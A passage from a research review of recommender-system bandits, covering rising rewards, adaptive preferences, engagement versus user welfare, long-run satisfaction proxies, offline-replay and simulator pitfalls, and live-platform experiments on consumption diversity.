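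### Arms that improve with use

In *Stochastic Rising Bandits*, Metelli, Trovò and colleagues (2022) studied arms whose expected reward grows with the number of plays and never falls. The best policy is to play a single arm throughout, a result they credit to earlier work by Heidari and colleagues.

To prove this, suppose a policy plays an arm n times out of T. It collects the arm's first n rewards, which are its lowest, so their average can't exceed the arm's average over T plays. This holds for every arm, so no mixture can beat always playing the arm with the highest average over T plays. The argument also covers sensitization that fades during a rest, since an interruption can only lower the later rewards.

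Choosing an arm whose reward rises with repeated play requires looking ahead. Suppose arm A always gives 0.5, while arm B gives 0.2 on its first play and 0.1 more on each further play, up to 0.9. The greedy policy plays A forever. Over seven rounds both arms earn 3.5, but over 20 rounds B earns 15.2 and A earns 10. Rotting bandits don't require looking ahead, because their rewards only fall with repeated play.

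When the reward curves are unknown, an arm's low rewards so far don't rule out that it is about to improve. Metelli and colleagues prove that without further assumptions, every learning algorithm can have regret that grows in proportion to T. They therefore assume that each play adds no more to an arm's reward than the previous play did, so the latest increase is an upper limit on all later ones. If B has earned 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 in three plays, its reward on the eighth play can be at most 0.4 + 5 × 0.1 = 0.9, which is enough to justify playing it instead of A.

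When rewards are noisy, Metelli and colleagues average them over a window of recent plays. Their regret bound has one term that grows roughly as T^(2/3) and another that depends on how long the arms keep improving. *Rising Rested Bandits* (2024), on the same kind of arm, likewise notes that the problem is easier when rewards soon level off. Exploration in this setting means playing the same arm many times, because its eventual reward is hard to predict from a single try.

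In the test on real data, the arms were machine-learning programs that classified film reviews and improved with training, so no human tastes were involved. It is plausible that rewards never fall for such programs, but much less plausible for a song.

*Linear Bandits with Memory* also models growing interest with a positive exponent. In that case, if the user starts without any bias from past exposure, the best item stays the best because each play makes it more attractive. An algorithm that picks the wrong item loses reward in that round and also misses a chance to make the best item more attractive.

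Starting conditions can make the greedy policy perform poorly even then. In one example, item 1 gives a small reward at once, while item 2 gives nothing the first time but far more later, so the greedy policy never tries item 2. For one parameter value, repeating item 1 earns at most 0.3 per round, while repeating item 2 soon earns about 2. The better policy also repeats a single item, so its gain comes from one unrewarding trial rather than from lasting variety.

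If the exponent is unknown, Clerici and colleagues run several versions of their algorithm with different exponents and let another bandit choose among them. In their experiment, the true exponent was −3 and the candidates ran from −4 to 0. They left out positive values because, from an unbiased start, the best policy for all of them, as for 0, is to repeat the best item. To choose a policy from such a start, a service only needs to know whether there is satiation and how strong it is.

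### Choices that shape later choices

In the models above, the recommender decides what the user consumes. Agarwal and Brown (2022), in *Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences*, let the user choose from a menu of k items out of n. Each item has a score, and the user picks item i from menu K with probability

$$\frac{s_i}{\sum_{j \in K} s_j}.$$

The scores depend on the user's memory, which is each item's share of all past choices. The recommender isn't given the rule that links memory to scores. Each item earns the recommender a reward when chosen, such as advertising revenue, and these rewards can change at any time.

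The effects of early choices can be hard to undo. In one of the paper's constructions, item 1 gives high rewards for the first half of the period and item 2 for the second half, but item 2 becomes less attractive the more often the user has chosen item 1. Suppose the switch comes after 1,000 rounds, and the user has chosen item 1 in 80 per cent of them. The user then picks item 2 from a two-item menu at most 17 per cent of the time. After another 1,000 rounds without item 1, the figure is only 37.5 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for someone who had never chosen item 1. All past choices count equally, so halving an item's share takes as many rounds without it as the user has already completed.

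The recommender has to decide how strongly to promote item 1 before it knows what reward item 2 will give. Agarwal and Brown use this example to prove that no algorithm can keep regret low against the best mix of choices available to a user with a balanced history. They therefore use a weaker benchmark, the best mix that the recommender could bring about regardless of the user's history.

This benchmark excludes concentrated consumption. Suppose there are ten items, menus of two and scores that can range from 0.4 to 1. Even if an item is on every menu, a user with an unfavourable history picks it with probability 0.4 / (0.4 + 1), or 29 per cent, so the benchmark can't include a mix in which it has a larger share. But if every score stays high enough, nearly all mixes with sufficiently high entropy (high consumption diversity, in this report's terms) are close to a mix in the benchmark.

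The algorithm starts by showing the items the user has chosen least, which moves the user's memory towards equal shares. It learns how small changes in memory affect the scores, extrapolates to other histories, and then steers the user towards mixes of items that earn high reward. Its regret grows roughly as T^(3/4). The extrapolation works only when the scores depend on memory in certain ways, such as through simple polynomials of past shares.

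Agarwal and Brown see this as an argument for requiring variety, since variety keeps users away from habits that are hard to reverse. The argument is sound if one expects rewards to change unpredictably. But the low regret comes partly from removing concentrated mixes from the benchmark, and some of those mixes might have produced more reward. The rewards also belong to the platform, so the theorem doesn't show that users with varied consumption are happier.

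The case for variety weakens if users forget. *Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences* (Agarwal and Brown, 2024) models users who give older choices less weight and whose liking for an item grows roughly in proportion to its share of their memory. The recommender can then compete with nearly every mix of items, including those dominated by one item. The regret bound is lowest, again about T^(3/4), when memory extends over roughly √T rounds. With much longer memories, the recommender can't change users' habits quickly enough when rewards change.

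For very short memories, they propose an algorithm that keeps one target item on every menu and fills the other places with the items the user remembers least. Suppose an item's score is 0.1 plus 0.9 times its share of memory, the menu has two places and the catalogue is large. The target starts with an even chance against an unfamiliar item, but each choice makes it more familiar, and its share eventually settles at about 90 per cent. Because the alternative changes nearly every time, a measure of how often the menu changes would not show that the user mostly consumes the same item.

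These results depend on users liking items more as they become familiar with them. Agarwal and Brown prove that when memories are short and preferences can follow almost any smooth pattern, no algorithm can keep regret low within a very large number of rounds, even if the rewards never change.

### Variety that keeps tastes stable

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, ask whether a recommender can satisfy users without changing what they like. They represent a user's tastes p and an item q as lists of features, each scaled to length 1. The rating is the product p·q, and after each recommendation the tastes move to

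$$p + \eta\,(p \cdot q)\,q,$$

scaled back to length 1. Users move towards items they like and away from items they dislike, and η sets how strongly.

In this model, a service can easily get high ratings by repeating any item that the user likes even slightly. With η = 0.5, a user who initially rates an item 0.5 out of a possible 1 rates it 0.65 after one recommendation, 0.79 after two and 0.97 after five. However long the service repeats the item, its ratings fall short of perfect by a total of only about 1.3 points. The user's tastes end up matching the item, which Dean and Morgenstern call *mode collapse*.

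They therefore propose another reward, the similarity between the user's current tastes and their original ones. Unless an item matches the original tastes exactly, repeating it causes a lasting change in tastes, so regret grows in proportion to time T. A random mix of items can keep tastes close to the original ones, with regret that grows only as log T.

Whether a mix of items keeps a user's tastes balanced depends on which items it contains. Suppose a user likes comedy and drama equally. Showing films with comedy and drama features of (0.97, 0.26) and (0.26, 0.97) equally often keeps these tastes balanced, because both films contain some drama, which on average pulls back a user who has drifted towards comedy. Showing pure comedies and pure dramas equally often doesn't, because on average it strengthens each taste in proportion to its current strength, so a chance drift towards one genre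 isn't corrected.

In the mix that works, the user rates each film about 0.87, whereas repeating one of them would eventually bring its rating to almost 1. Variety would therefore lower the reward of a bandit that maximises ratings. The method also requires users to become less impressionable over time, and the service must have, or be able to estimate, their original tastes. Stable tastes aren't always desirable, since a listener may be glad to have learned to enjoy jazz.

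Models commonly assume either that users' tastes move towards recommended content or that they move away from it, and a survey by Dean and colleagues describes many examples. Boredom moves tastes away, as Dean and Morgenstern point out, because it makes repeated content less attractive. The survey also mentions bandit algorithms for short-lived changes in preference, including one by Khosravi and colleagues (2023). A service that assumes the wrong direction will give users too much variety or too little.

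### When engagement and welfare diverge

People's choices in the moment may not reflect what they want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) models a platform that wants to benefit its users but can observe only their engagement. In the model, users can have long sessions that they get little out of, and some changes can steadily raise engagement until users suddenly quit. Whether more engagement makes users better or worse off depends on how the content changes.

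A simple invented example shows what this could mean for a bandit. A service offers short clips and documentaries. After a clip, the user goes on to another video with probability 0.9, but each clip leaves them worse off by 0.1 once they take the lost time into account. After a documentary, they go on with probability 0.5, and each one leaves them better off by 0.8. If the service picks each video at random and a share a of them are clips, the average session has

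$$\frac{1}{0.5-0.4a}$$

videos, and each is worth 0.8 − 0.9a to the user on average.

| Share of clips | Videos per session | Benefit to the user per session |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 | 1.60 |
| 50% | 3.3 | 1.17 |
| 80% | 5.6 | 0.44 |
| 88% | 6.8 | 0.05 |
| 100% | 10.0 | −1.00 |

A bandit rewarded for the number of videos watched would increase the share of clips at every step. If users stop opening the app once sessions no longer benefit them, engagement rises to almost seven videos as that share grows, then drops to zero when the share passes 89 per cent. Short tests run before that point would all show engagement rising.

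Variety is greatest with an even mix of clips and documentaries. Moving to that mix from 80 per cent clips cuts engagement by 40 per cent but raises the benefit to users from 0.44 to 1.17, so an engagement bandit would reject the change. Moving to it from documentaries alone raises engagement by two thirds but lowers the benefit by about a quarter. The bandit would keep that change, and the service might conclude that variety helps users. If users were tired of one kind of documentary, adding another kind could raise both engagement and benefit, but the service couldn't distinguish this case from the previous one by engagement alone.

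### Exploration saturation

Ayiku, Emebo and Osei (2026), in *Modeling User Exploration Saturation*, look for the point at which more novelty stops helping a user. If E is the amount of exploration and U the user's utility, a user has reached *exploration saturation* when

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid E]}{\partial E} \le 0.$$

This includes a flat curve, so users for whom variety makes no difference count as saturated along with those it harms.

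The study used about a million film ratings by 6,040 MovieLens users and 19 million plays by 1,000 Last.fm users. The researchers generated lists with four standard recommenders and grouped them by how evenly they were spread over different kinds of content. One measure of utility was whether a list contained the item the user chose next. On Last.fm, this hit rate fell steadily as variety increased for one recommender, while for another it rose and then levelled off. The curves for MovieLens were flatter. Many users in both datasets reached saturation early, and on MovieLens this was especially common among users with short histories.

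None of these users saw the lists, so we can't tell from the study how they would have responded to them. The researchers also didn't vary exploration themselves, so uncertainty could explain both the variety and the low hit rate. A recommender with uncertain estimates of a user's preferences may produce a more varied list and also be more likely to miss the next item.

The result for short histories may be an artefact of the method. The study places a user's saturation point at the first step up in variety that doesn't raise their hit rate. If variety had no effect and every list had a 5 per cent chance of containing the next item, a user with four lists at each level of variety would usually have no hits at either of the first two levels. Their hit rate would not rise, so the study would count them as saturated. Under these assumptions, the hit rate would not rise at the first step for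 85 per cent of such users, compared with 57 per cent of users with 100 lists at each level. Users with short histories would therefore seem to tolerate less novelty even if everyone's tolerance were the same.

Ayiku and colleagues recommend adjusting the amount of exploration to each user. This is reasonable, since the rise-then-fall example also has a best level of variety, which would depend on how quickly a user's exposure fades. But their data don't provide a way to find that level.

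### Variety that sustains creators

Recommendations also affect what content is available. Creators compete for exposure, and Dean and colleagues describe models in which this competition changes how much effort creators put into quality, whether they specialise and whether they resort to clickbait. Agarwal and Brown cite earlier modelling work in which smaller creators leave a platform because they get too little traffic. Exploration could keep such creators active by showing their work to more users, though some of those users would rather watch something else today.

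Suppose a service has two creators. A's videos give users an average reward of 0.6 and B's give 0.5, and B will stop making videos unless a fifth of the recommendations go to B. Showing only A gives 0.6 per video this year, while supporting B gives 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.58. If A moves to a rival next year, a service that supported B can still give 0.5 per video, while one that didn't has nothing to show. Over the two years, supporting B gives a higher expected reward if the chance of losing A is above 4 per cent.

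The 0.02 would count as regret in an ordinary bandit problem, because the benchmark assumes that both arms will always be available. According to Dean and colleagues, most recommender simulators also treat the available content as fixed, and researchers have mostly modelled viewers and creators separately. A simulator that includes boredom but not creators would therefore leave out this benefit of variety.

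Users also share the benefit of keeping B, but each user who sees a less enjoyable video bears that loss alone. On a service with a million users, B will stay even if one person never sees B's videos. A bandit that maximises each user's reward separately would therefore show everyone only A's videos, and B would leave.

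## Measuring and simulating long-run satisfaction

The benefits of variety may take months to appear, but a bandit needs a reward soon enough to choose the next item. Researchers look for early signals of long-run satisfaction, ask users directly, or test algorithms on recorded and simulated behaviour, but with any of these methods they can draw the wrong conclusions about boredom.

### A rare and slow outcome

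Wang, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, followed 2 million infrequent visitors to a very large recommendation platform for 20 weeks. By the end, only about 2.3 per cent had become frequent visitors. When the researchers extended the period to 40 weeks, users who became frequent visitors took 15 weeks on average to do so. Some took less than a month, while others alternated between frequent and infrequent visiting.

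Suppose a better recommender raised the share from 2.3 to 2.4 per cent. By the usual formula, an experiment would need about 360,000 users in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. It would also take five months. In that time each user might see thousands of recommendations, go on holiday or try a rival service, so the effect of any one recommendation would be far too small to detect.

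### Updating on part of the outcome

*Impatient Bandits* (McDonald, Maystre and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem for new podcasts on Spotify. Each arm is a new show, and the reward is the number of days on which a user listens to it in the 59 days after first trying it. A show's average reward is called its *stickiness*, which was between 2.6 and 4.6 days for half of the shows in the data. A bandit that waits for the full reward learns nothing for two months, and by then the shows are no longer new.

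Part of the reward arrives every day, however. Each listener produces a trace of 59 ones and zeros, one for each day. From 200 older shows, the algorithm learns the typical trace μ, how shows differ from it (the matrix Σ) and how listeners to the same show differ from one another (the matrix V). When it has seen the first ℓ days of a listener's trace z, it updates its estimate of the new show's average trace for all 59 days:

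$$\mu' = \mu + \Sigma_{\text{all},\ell}\,(\Sigma_{\ell,\ell}+V_{\ell,\ell})^{-1}\,(z_{\ell}-\mu_{\ell}).$$

The last bracket is the difference between what the listener did and what the algorithm predicted. The first matrix uses that difference to correct the predictions for later days, to the extent that early and late listening were correlated for older shows. V makes the correction smaller, because one listener's behavior is weak evidence about a show.

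An invented example reduces the trace to two numbers. Suppose listeners to older shows returned on 1 day in the first week and 2 days after that, on average. The shows' first-week averages had a variance of 0.04, and a covariance of 0.12 with their later averages. Single listeners had a variance of 1 in the first week, which falls to 0.01 for the average of 100 listeners. If 100 people try a new show and return on 1.3 days in the first week, the estimate for the later weeks becomes

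$$2 + \frac{0.12}{0.04+0.01}\times 0.3 = 2.72.$$

With only ten listeners, it would be 2.26.

The algorithm then chooses shows by Thompson sampling from its current probability distribution for each show's stickiness. The next day it adds another day of data for everyone who received an earlier recommendation, and updates the distributions. With enough listeners, eight days of data explained half of the variation in stickiness between shows, and a month explained 95 per cent.

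McDonald and colleagues tested the algorithm on 200 newer shows, using recorded listening to simulate 180 days of recommendations. A version that waited for full rewards made poor recommendations for the first two months. Another version used a proxy, whether the listener came back on the second day. It did as well as the new algorithm for about a month, then stopped improving because it had settled on a few shows that were not the best. The new algorithm came close to an oracle that had immediate access to each listener's full trace.

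The researchers later extended this work and tested the idea on Spotify. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the advantage came from what the algorithm had learned from the older shows. Without that knowledge, it did about as badly as the algorithm that waited.

The live test covered hundreds of millions of users over two months, on a shelf of podcasts new to the listener. Spotify ranked the shows by the probability that a user would try the show, multiplied by the estimated number of days they would then listen. The existing system estimated listening days only from people who had discovered the show at least 60 days earlier. The new version also used the incomplete listening records of people who had discovered it more recently. Listening days per recommendation rose by 7 per cent across all shows and by over 50 per cent for recent releases.

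Across the whole shelf, users tried slightly fewer new shows per recommendation. This can happen when the ranking works as intended. For example, a show that 10 per cent of users try and then play on 3 days earns 0.3 days per recommendation, while one that 8 per cent try and then play on 5 days earns 0.4. The test supports using early data, but it provides no evidence for Thompson sampling because neither version explored deliberately.

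The method deals with delay rather than boredom. Its model gives each listener one recommendation, so it can't represent how one recommendation affects the next. Its reward also favours habits, and counts a day of listening as a gain even if the listener would otherwise have played another podcast. However, Zhang and colleagues report that earlier tests of the same ranking formula increased use of the whole app.

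### Which behaviours predict return visits

Wang and colleagues looked for a proxy for return visits to a whole platform. They sorted its content into 10,000 topics and compared infrequent visitors who became frequent ones with those who did not. The candidate behaviours included repeat consumption, how much of each item people finished, how soon they came back to particular pages, and three measures of consumption diversity. These measures were Shannon entropy, the number of topics divided by the number of items, and evenness, calculated as the entropy minus the highest entropy possible for that number of topics.

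These can move in opposite directions, as with this invented user.

| | First two weeks | Two weeks later in the year |
|---|---|---|
| Items in each topic | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 8, 4, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Entropy (bits) | 2.00 | 2.52 |
| Topics per item | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Evenness (bits) | 0.00 | −0.48 |

The people who became frequent visitors changed in much the same way. Their interests became broader as measured by entropy, which rose, but more concentrated as measured by topics per item and evenness, which both fell. They also repeated items more, and the share of their topics that they frequently revisited rose from 15 to 47 per cent.

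Wang and colleagues then trained a model to predict, from the first four weeks, who would be a frequent visitor at the end. Given one user who became a frequent visitor and one who didn't, the model gave the frequent visitor the higher score 69 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. Among users who had consumed similar amounts at the start, the figure was only 57 to 63 per cent, so part of the model's success probably came from how active people already were.

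The most useful predictor was the time between visits to the homepage, which is nearly the same as visiting frequency. Entropy, or its change over the first four weeks, was among the top five predictors at every level of activity. So diversity helped predict return visits, but entropy also tends to grow with the number of items a person consumes.

The researchers next used both predictors as rewards in live tests. For diversity, they multiplied the usual reward by

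$$e^{5\,(H_{\text{after}}-H_{\text{before}})},$$

where H is the entropy of the user's last two weeks, in natural logarithms, with and without the new item. An item that raises entropy by 0.05 earns 28 per cent more than usual, and one that lowers it by 0.05 earns 22 per cent less. Users went on to consume more topics. The platform's measure of overall enjoyment also rose, and the gain grew during the test.

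The test is better evidence than the correlation because the researchers changed the recommender and observed the effect. But they used another proxy for long-run visits. Repeat consumption had also risen among the same users, and they didn't test a reward for it, so the test can't show that variety was the better target.

More recently, Pinterest has used revisits as its proxy. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports that revisits were less sparse than some other signals, such as long clicks and shares, and that using them improved long-term retention in an experiment with 24 million users.

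### How a good proxy goes bad

Clinical trials also often use proxies when the real outcome takes too long to observe, as *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023) mentions. But a proxy that predicts retention well may stop doing so once an algorithm optimizes for it.

One reason is that the proxy and the outcome may share a cause. Suppose half of a service's users are enthusiasts, who explore ten topics and have an 80 per cent chance of staying. The rest explore four topics and have a 40 per cent chance. Across all users, retention rises by almost 7 percentage points with each extra topic explored. If the service pushes everyone to explore three more topics, this correlation predicts a gain of 20 points. But exploring doesn't turn anyone into an enthusiast, so the real gain could be zero, or negative if the extra topics are dull.

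An algorithm rewarded on a proxy also favours the items for which the proxy is most misleading. For example, 60 per cent of listeners might finish a two-part crime podcast the next day and never open it again. Only 5 per cent might return to a weekly comedy the next day, but people play it on four later days on average. A bandit rewarded for second-day returns will choose the crime podcast, even though second-day returns could still predict stickiness quite well across all podcasts. McDonald and colleagues' second-day bandit settled on poor shows in this way.

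To estimate a long-run effect from proxies alone, researchers generally have to assume that the whole effect passes through those proxies. According to *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023), they can't test this assumption in practice. The assumption is doubtful for variety, because a more varied feed could raise this week's clicks through novelty while making the service less useful in ways that clicks don't measure.

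### Asking users

Surveys can detect differences in satisfaction that don't show up in behaviour. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building* (Higley, Burke and colleagues, 2025) describes POPROX, a research platform that has emailed subscribers a personalised daily selection of Associated Press articles since January 2025. Many readers only skim the headlines, so a satisfied reader and a bored one may both click on nothing.

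POPROX sends its readers a short survey every week. The questions repeat every five weeks and cover perceptions of the newsletter, the experience of reading it and whether it meets readers' needs, with personal characteristics in the fifth week. To keep the survey short, the team measures each concept with a single question from an established scale. Even so, very few readers respond. Readers are unpaid volunteers, and the team is considering incentives.

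Boredom would be hard to measure on this schedule. If readers get a question every five weeks, a two-month study collects at most two answers from each. Low response could also hide boredom if bored readers answer less often. Suppose 500 of 1,000 readers are satisfied and 500 are bored. If 10 per cent of the satisfied readers and 2 per cent of the bored ones answer, 50 of the 60 answers, or 83 per cent, come from satisfied readers.

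Higley and colleagues found almost no published research on how users' experience of a recommender changes over time. They found little guidance on how long a change to a recommender takes to have an effect or how long the effect lasts. A researcher who adds variety to a newsletter therefore has to guess when to ask readers about it.

Platforms may also have little reason to ask questions that could embarrass them. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long Term User Value* (2025) suggests using outside surveys to ask users whether they regret the time they spent or feel a loss of self-control. The answers could help distinguish variety that people value from variety that merely keeps them scrolling.

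### Why replaying old data fails

Live tests are slow and can annoy users, so researchers often test new algorithms on old data first. In the *replay* method, a service records what happens when it recommends items at random. The new algorithm then chooses an item for each recorded round. If its choice matches the recorded one, it receives the recorded reward. Otherwise, it skips the round. If rewards are fixed, the average reward is a fair estimate of what the algorithm would earn.

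If rewards depend on past choices, each recorded reward reflects what the service had already shown the user, not what the new policy would have shown them. In the example from the first section, a favourite song, A, needs two rounds of rest to recover fully, and B is background music. Suppose the service recorded a long random sequence with equal shares of A and B.

| Policy | True reward per round | Replay estimate |
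|---|---|---|
| A every time | 0 | 3.75 |
| B every time | 4 | 4.00 |
| Greedy (A, B, A, B, …) | 4.5 | 5.75 |
| Patient (A, B, B, A, B, B, …) | 6 | 5.58 |

Replay makes constant repetition look almost as good as background music, because the listener in the record had often had a rest from A before hearing it again. It also wrongly ranks the greedy policy above the patient one. When the greedy policy chooses A, replay skips any extra plays of B until it reaches a play of A in the record, but those skipped plays still gave the listener a rest from A. More data wouldn't correct these errors.

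One solution is to count a reward only if the record also matches the policy's earlier choices, as far back as those choices affect the user's boredom. With two arms and a memory of ten rounds, about one stretch in 1,024 will match. That is feasible with hundreds of millions of records, as in the Criteo simulation, but with ten genres only one stretch in ten billion would match. *Importance weighting* gives more weight to recorded sequences that the new policy would have been likely to produce. It has the same problem, because a few rare sequences get very large weights and make the estimate vary widely. Gao and colleagues give this as a reason for using a simulator instead.

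Other common tests check whether a recommended list contains the items a user went on to choose. These tests treat the user's preferences as fixed and don't measure rewards over time.

### Simulated users who quit when bored

Gao and colleagues based their simulator, KuaiEnv, on an unusual Kuaishou dataset in which nearly every user had watched every video. A simulated user's interest in a video is fixed at the share of it that the real user watched. The data contain no reaction to repetition, so the researchers added their own rule that the user gets bored and quits if too many recent videos share a category tag with the current one. In the main test, the user quits if the current video shares even one tag with the previous video.

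They justify the rule with their observational study of Kuaishou users, but that study doesn't show that users leave after two similar videos.

They added a similar rule to a simulator of shoppers on Taobao, where each product is a list of 27 numbers between 0 and 1. The shopper quits if a new product is within 3 units of any of the last five. If products are spread evenly over this space, two random ones are only about 2.1 units apart, so even random recommendations would almost always end the session. This may be why random choice did no better than other methods at keeping simulated shoppers from quitting. The rule requires much more contrast between products than most people would mean by variety.

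Their recommender, CIRS, has its own model of boredom. It divides a user's interest in an item by 1 + e, where

$$e = \alpha\beta \sum_{\text{past items}} \exp\left(-\frac{\text{time since the item}\times\text{distance}}{\tau}\right).$$

Here α is the user's sensitivity to repetition, β is how quickly the item becomes tiresome, and τ sets how far the effect reaches. CIRS estimates α and β from logged behaviour. For an identical item the distance is zero, so its contribution is 1 however long ago the user saw it, and in the model the effect of repeating a song does not fade within a session.

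When CIRS plans its recommendations, it multiplies e by ten, a number the researchers set by hand. They chose the τ used in planning by testing how well CIRS did in the simulators. The strength of boredom in its plans therefore reflects the simulated users at least as much as real ones.

When KuaiEnv sessions were capped at 100 videos, CIRS earned the highest total satisfaction. A version without the boredom model also learned to reach 100 videos, so CIRS's advantage over it came from better-liked videos rather than longer sessions. UCB had the highest satisfaction per video but the shortest sessions. Without the quitting rule, every session would have run to 100 videos, and UCB would probably have earned the highest total satisfaction.

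The ranking of methods also depends on how easily the users get bored. When Gao and colleagues extended the KuaiEnv rule to cover the last four or more videos, CIRS did no better than simpler methods. With five videos, it did worse than the ordinary prediction model from which it had learned users' interests.

### Language models as users

Newer simulators use a language model to play the user. In *SimUSER* (Bougie and Watanabe, 2025), each simulated user has an age, an occupation, a personality and a memory of past ratings, all based on a real person's history. Before deciding whether the user continues, the model estimates the user's satisfaction, tiredness and emotion. The simulator has no programmed boredom rule, but its tiredness estimates are not measurements of real people.

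In one of their tests of repetition, Bougie and Watanabe had a recommender show 50 simulated users only action and horror films. The users rated 500 random films after 5, 20 and 50 pages. Their ratings of action and horror tended to rise, especially after 20 pages, whereas boredom would have lowered them. Their ratings of very different genres generally fell. The researchers believe the test successfully reproduced the mere exposure effect, though they call for further tests.

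The design of the simulator's memory could also explain this result. The simulator stores the films that a user watches and likes, then retrieves similar ones when it rates a new film. After 50 pages of action and horror, the memory is full of those genres, and a language model that reads a list of liked action films will predict that the user likes action. To find out whether people respond the same way, researchers would have to limit real viewers to the same genres.

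Bougie and Watanabe compared their simulator with 55 real experiments on food recommendations. It predicted the number of pages people visited more accurately than two earlier simulators did. A simulator can predict page visits well without accurately predicting satisfaction months later.

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Recommender System Evaluation*, give their simulated users an explicit fatigue counter. Each action adds to the counter, and the user leaves when it reaches a limit. The cost of an action is

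$$F = C\left(\phi_{\max} - \frac{(\iota-\iota_{\min})(\phi_{\max}-\phi_{\min})}{\iota_{\max}-\iota_{\min}}\right),$$

where C depends on the type of action, ι is the user's interest in the page, and φ sets the range of costs. If C is 2 and φ runs from 0.5 to 1.5, an action costs 1 on the most interesting page and 3 on the least interesting one.

The counter limits the length of a session and has little to do with boredom. Its formula doesn't include repetition, so ten similar films use up as many points as ten different ones, unless the language model's output shows less interest in the similar ones. Enjoyable activities can even use up the most points. In one of the paper's examples, watching a film and giving it the top rating uses 10 of the 30 points available.

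The researchers checked that their simulated users ranked five recommenders in roughly the same order as two standard accuracy measures. Those measures compare recommended lists with people's recorded choices, so this agreement doesn't show that the simulated users get tired at the right time. In another check, simulated users set to be highly active clicked more than those set to be less active, which shows only that the setting works.

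### Getting out of the circle

A simulator whose users get bored will reward a recommender for variety, while one whose users grow fonder of whatever they see, as in *SimUSER*, will reward repetition. Neither result is evidence about real people, because each follows from an assumption the researchers built into the simulator, deliberately or not. The ElliQ simulation had the same weakness.

Such simulators are still useful for testing whether an algorithm can learn a given boredom rule, how quickly, and what happens when the rule is slightly wrong. To show that variety helps real users, researchers need to estimate the rule from data instead of assuming it. They could randomly vary the order and spacing of items for real users, then fit several rules to the results, including one with no boredom and one in which liking grows with repetition. The best rule is the one that most accurately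 predicts the ratings and departures of users whose data were not used in the fitting.

A rule for how repetition lowers ratings gets a stricter test if a new group of people sees spacings that were not used to fit it. Suppose a repeat lowers ratings by 0.5 points after one round and by 0.0625 after four. In a rebounding bandit, the loss after k rounds is λγᵏ, so these figures give γ = 0.5 and λ = 1. The model then predicts a loss of 0.25 points after two rounds, while a rule with a sharp threshold would predict either the full 0.5 or almost none. The new group's ratings after a two-round gap could show that one or both rules are wrong.

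Earlier studies provide parts of such a test. McAlister's model predicted soft-drink choices it had not been fitted to, but the students chose the order of their drinks themselves. Leqi and colleagues randomly assigned comics readers to sequences. Apart from the changes between blocks, however, the two fixed sequences returned to a genre after either one comic or five, so the recovery at intervals in between is unknown. Half an hour of reading also can't show whether boredom makes people leave a service months later. A simulator meant to predict retention would also have to predict how many people in each randomised group are still using the service at the end.

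## What experiments on live platforms found

A platform could test whether variety keeps people on a service by randomly giving some users more varied recommendations than others and counting how many remain a year later. None of the tests below does quite that. Most examine a related question, such as whether personalisation narrows what people consume, or whether people with broad tastes stay longer. The link between broad tastes and staying is only a correlation, so combining the two results does not show that personalisation drives people away.

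### Does personalisation narrow consumption?

*The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, by Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, reports an experiment that Spotify ran for two weeks in April and May 2019. It covered 852,937 paying users in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. All saw a shelf of ten podcasts near the top of the app's home page. For 405,401 users, a neural network chose the podcasts, based mainly on their music history. The other 447,536 saw the ten podcasts most popular with people of their age, gender and country.

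Personalisation raised the number of podcast streams per user by 28.9 per cent (±3.8 points) and the number of people who tried a podcast by 36.3 per cent (±3.0 points). Among users who streamed at least one podcast, the entropy of the categories they streamed, a measure of variety, was 11.5 per cent lower than in the comparison group.

That last comparison isn't fully randomised, because personalisation attracted people who would not otherwise have listened, and their tastes may differ. Holtz and colleagues therefore also estimated the effect on people who would have listened in either group. For them, entropy fell by 11.3 per cent (95 per cent interval 10.0 to 12.3).

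The result depends on which users are counted. Someone who plays no podcasts has an entropy of zero, so each new listener can raise the average over all users. With 36 per cent more listeners and 11.5 per cent less entropy per listener, that average should rise by about 20 per cent (1.36 × 0.885 ≈ 1.20). Holtz and colleagues found a rise of 21 per cent when they included everybody, so the same experiment could support the claim that personalisation broadens consumption.

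Some of the narrowing may also come from how podcasts are labelled. A stream of a show with four category tags counts as a quarter of a stream in each, which gives an entropy of 2 bits, while a stream of a show with one tag gives zero. People who became listeners because of personalisation streamed only about 1.5 podcasts each, so the number of tags per show strongly affects their entropy. Holtz and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the difference comes from this.

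Each person's podcasts became more alike, but differences between listeners grew by 6 per cent. Variety also fell among the podcasts that people found through search or in their own libraries, where entropy was 3.3 per cent lower (plus or minus 1.8 points).

Once the experiment ended, the differences shrank quickly, and some disappeared. In the following months, Spotify changed how often it showed podcasts on the home page, which makes the later figures harder to interpret. The study didn't measure whether people kept their subscriptions.

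*The Editor vs. the Algorithm* (2019) reports a similar narrowing in a field experiment at a major news outlet. The algorithm could attract more engagement than a human editor, but the editor did better with breaking news and with readers the algorithm had little data on. According to Holtz and colleagues, the narrowing at the news outlet also spread to parts of the site that were not personalised.

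An online shopping experiment had a different result. In *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, Lee and Hosanagar (2019) studied "customers who bought this also bought" recommendations with 1,138,238 users and 82,290 products. According to Holtz and colleagues, introducing the recommendations left individual users' purchases as varied as before or more varied, while total sales became more concentrated.

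These results are compatible because the experiments tested different things. The Spotify experiment compared personalised recommendations with popular ones, while the retail experiment tested the effect of adding a recommender. If a shop suggests a particular stove to everyone who buys a tent, each camper's purchases become more varied, but sales concentrate on that stove.

In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) estimated what would happen if Netflix replaced its recommender with a simpler one. They fitted a model of viewing choices to data on about 2 million US users and 7,000 titles over 35 days in early 2025. In the model, a title's appeal depends on what the user has watched before, plus a bonus if Netflix recommends it. They define engagement as the probability that a user watches something on a given day.

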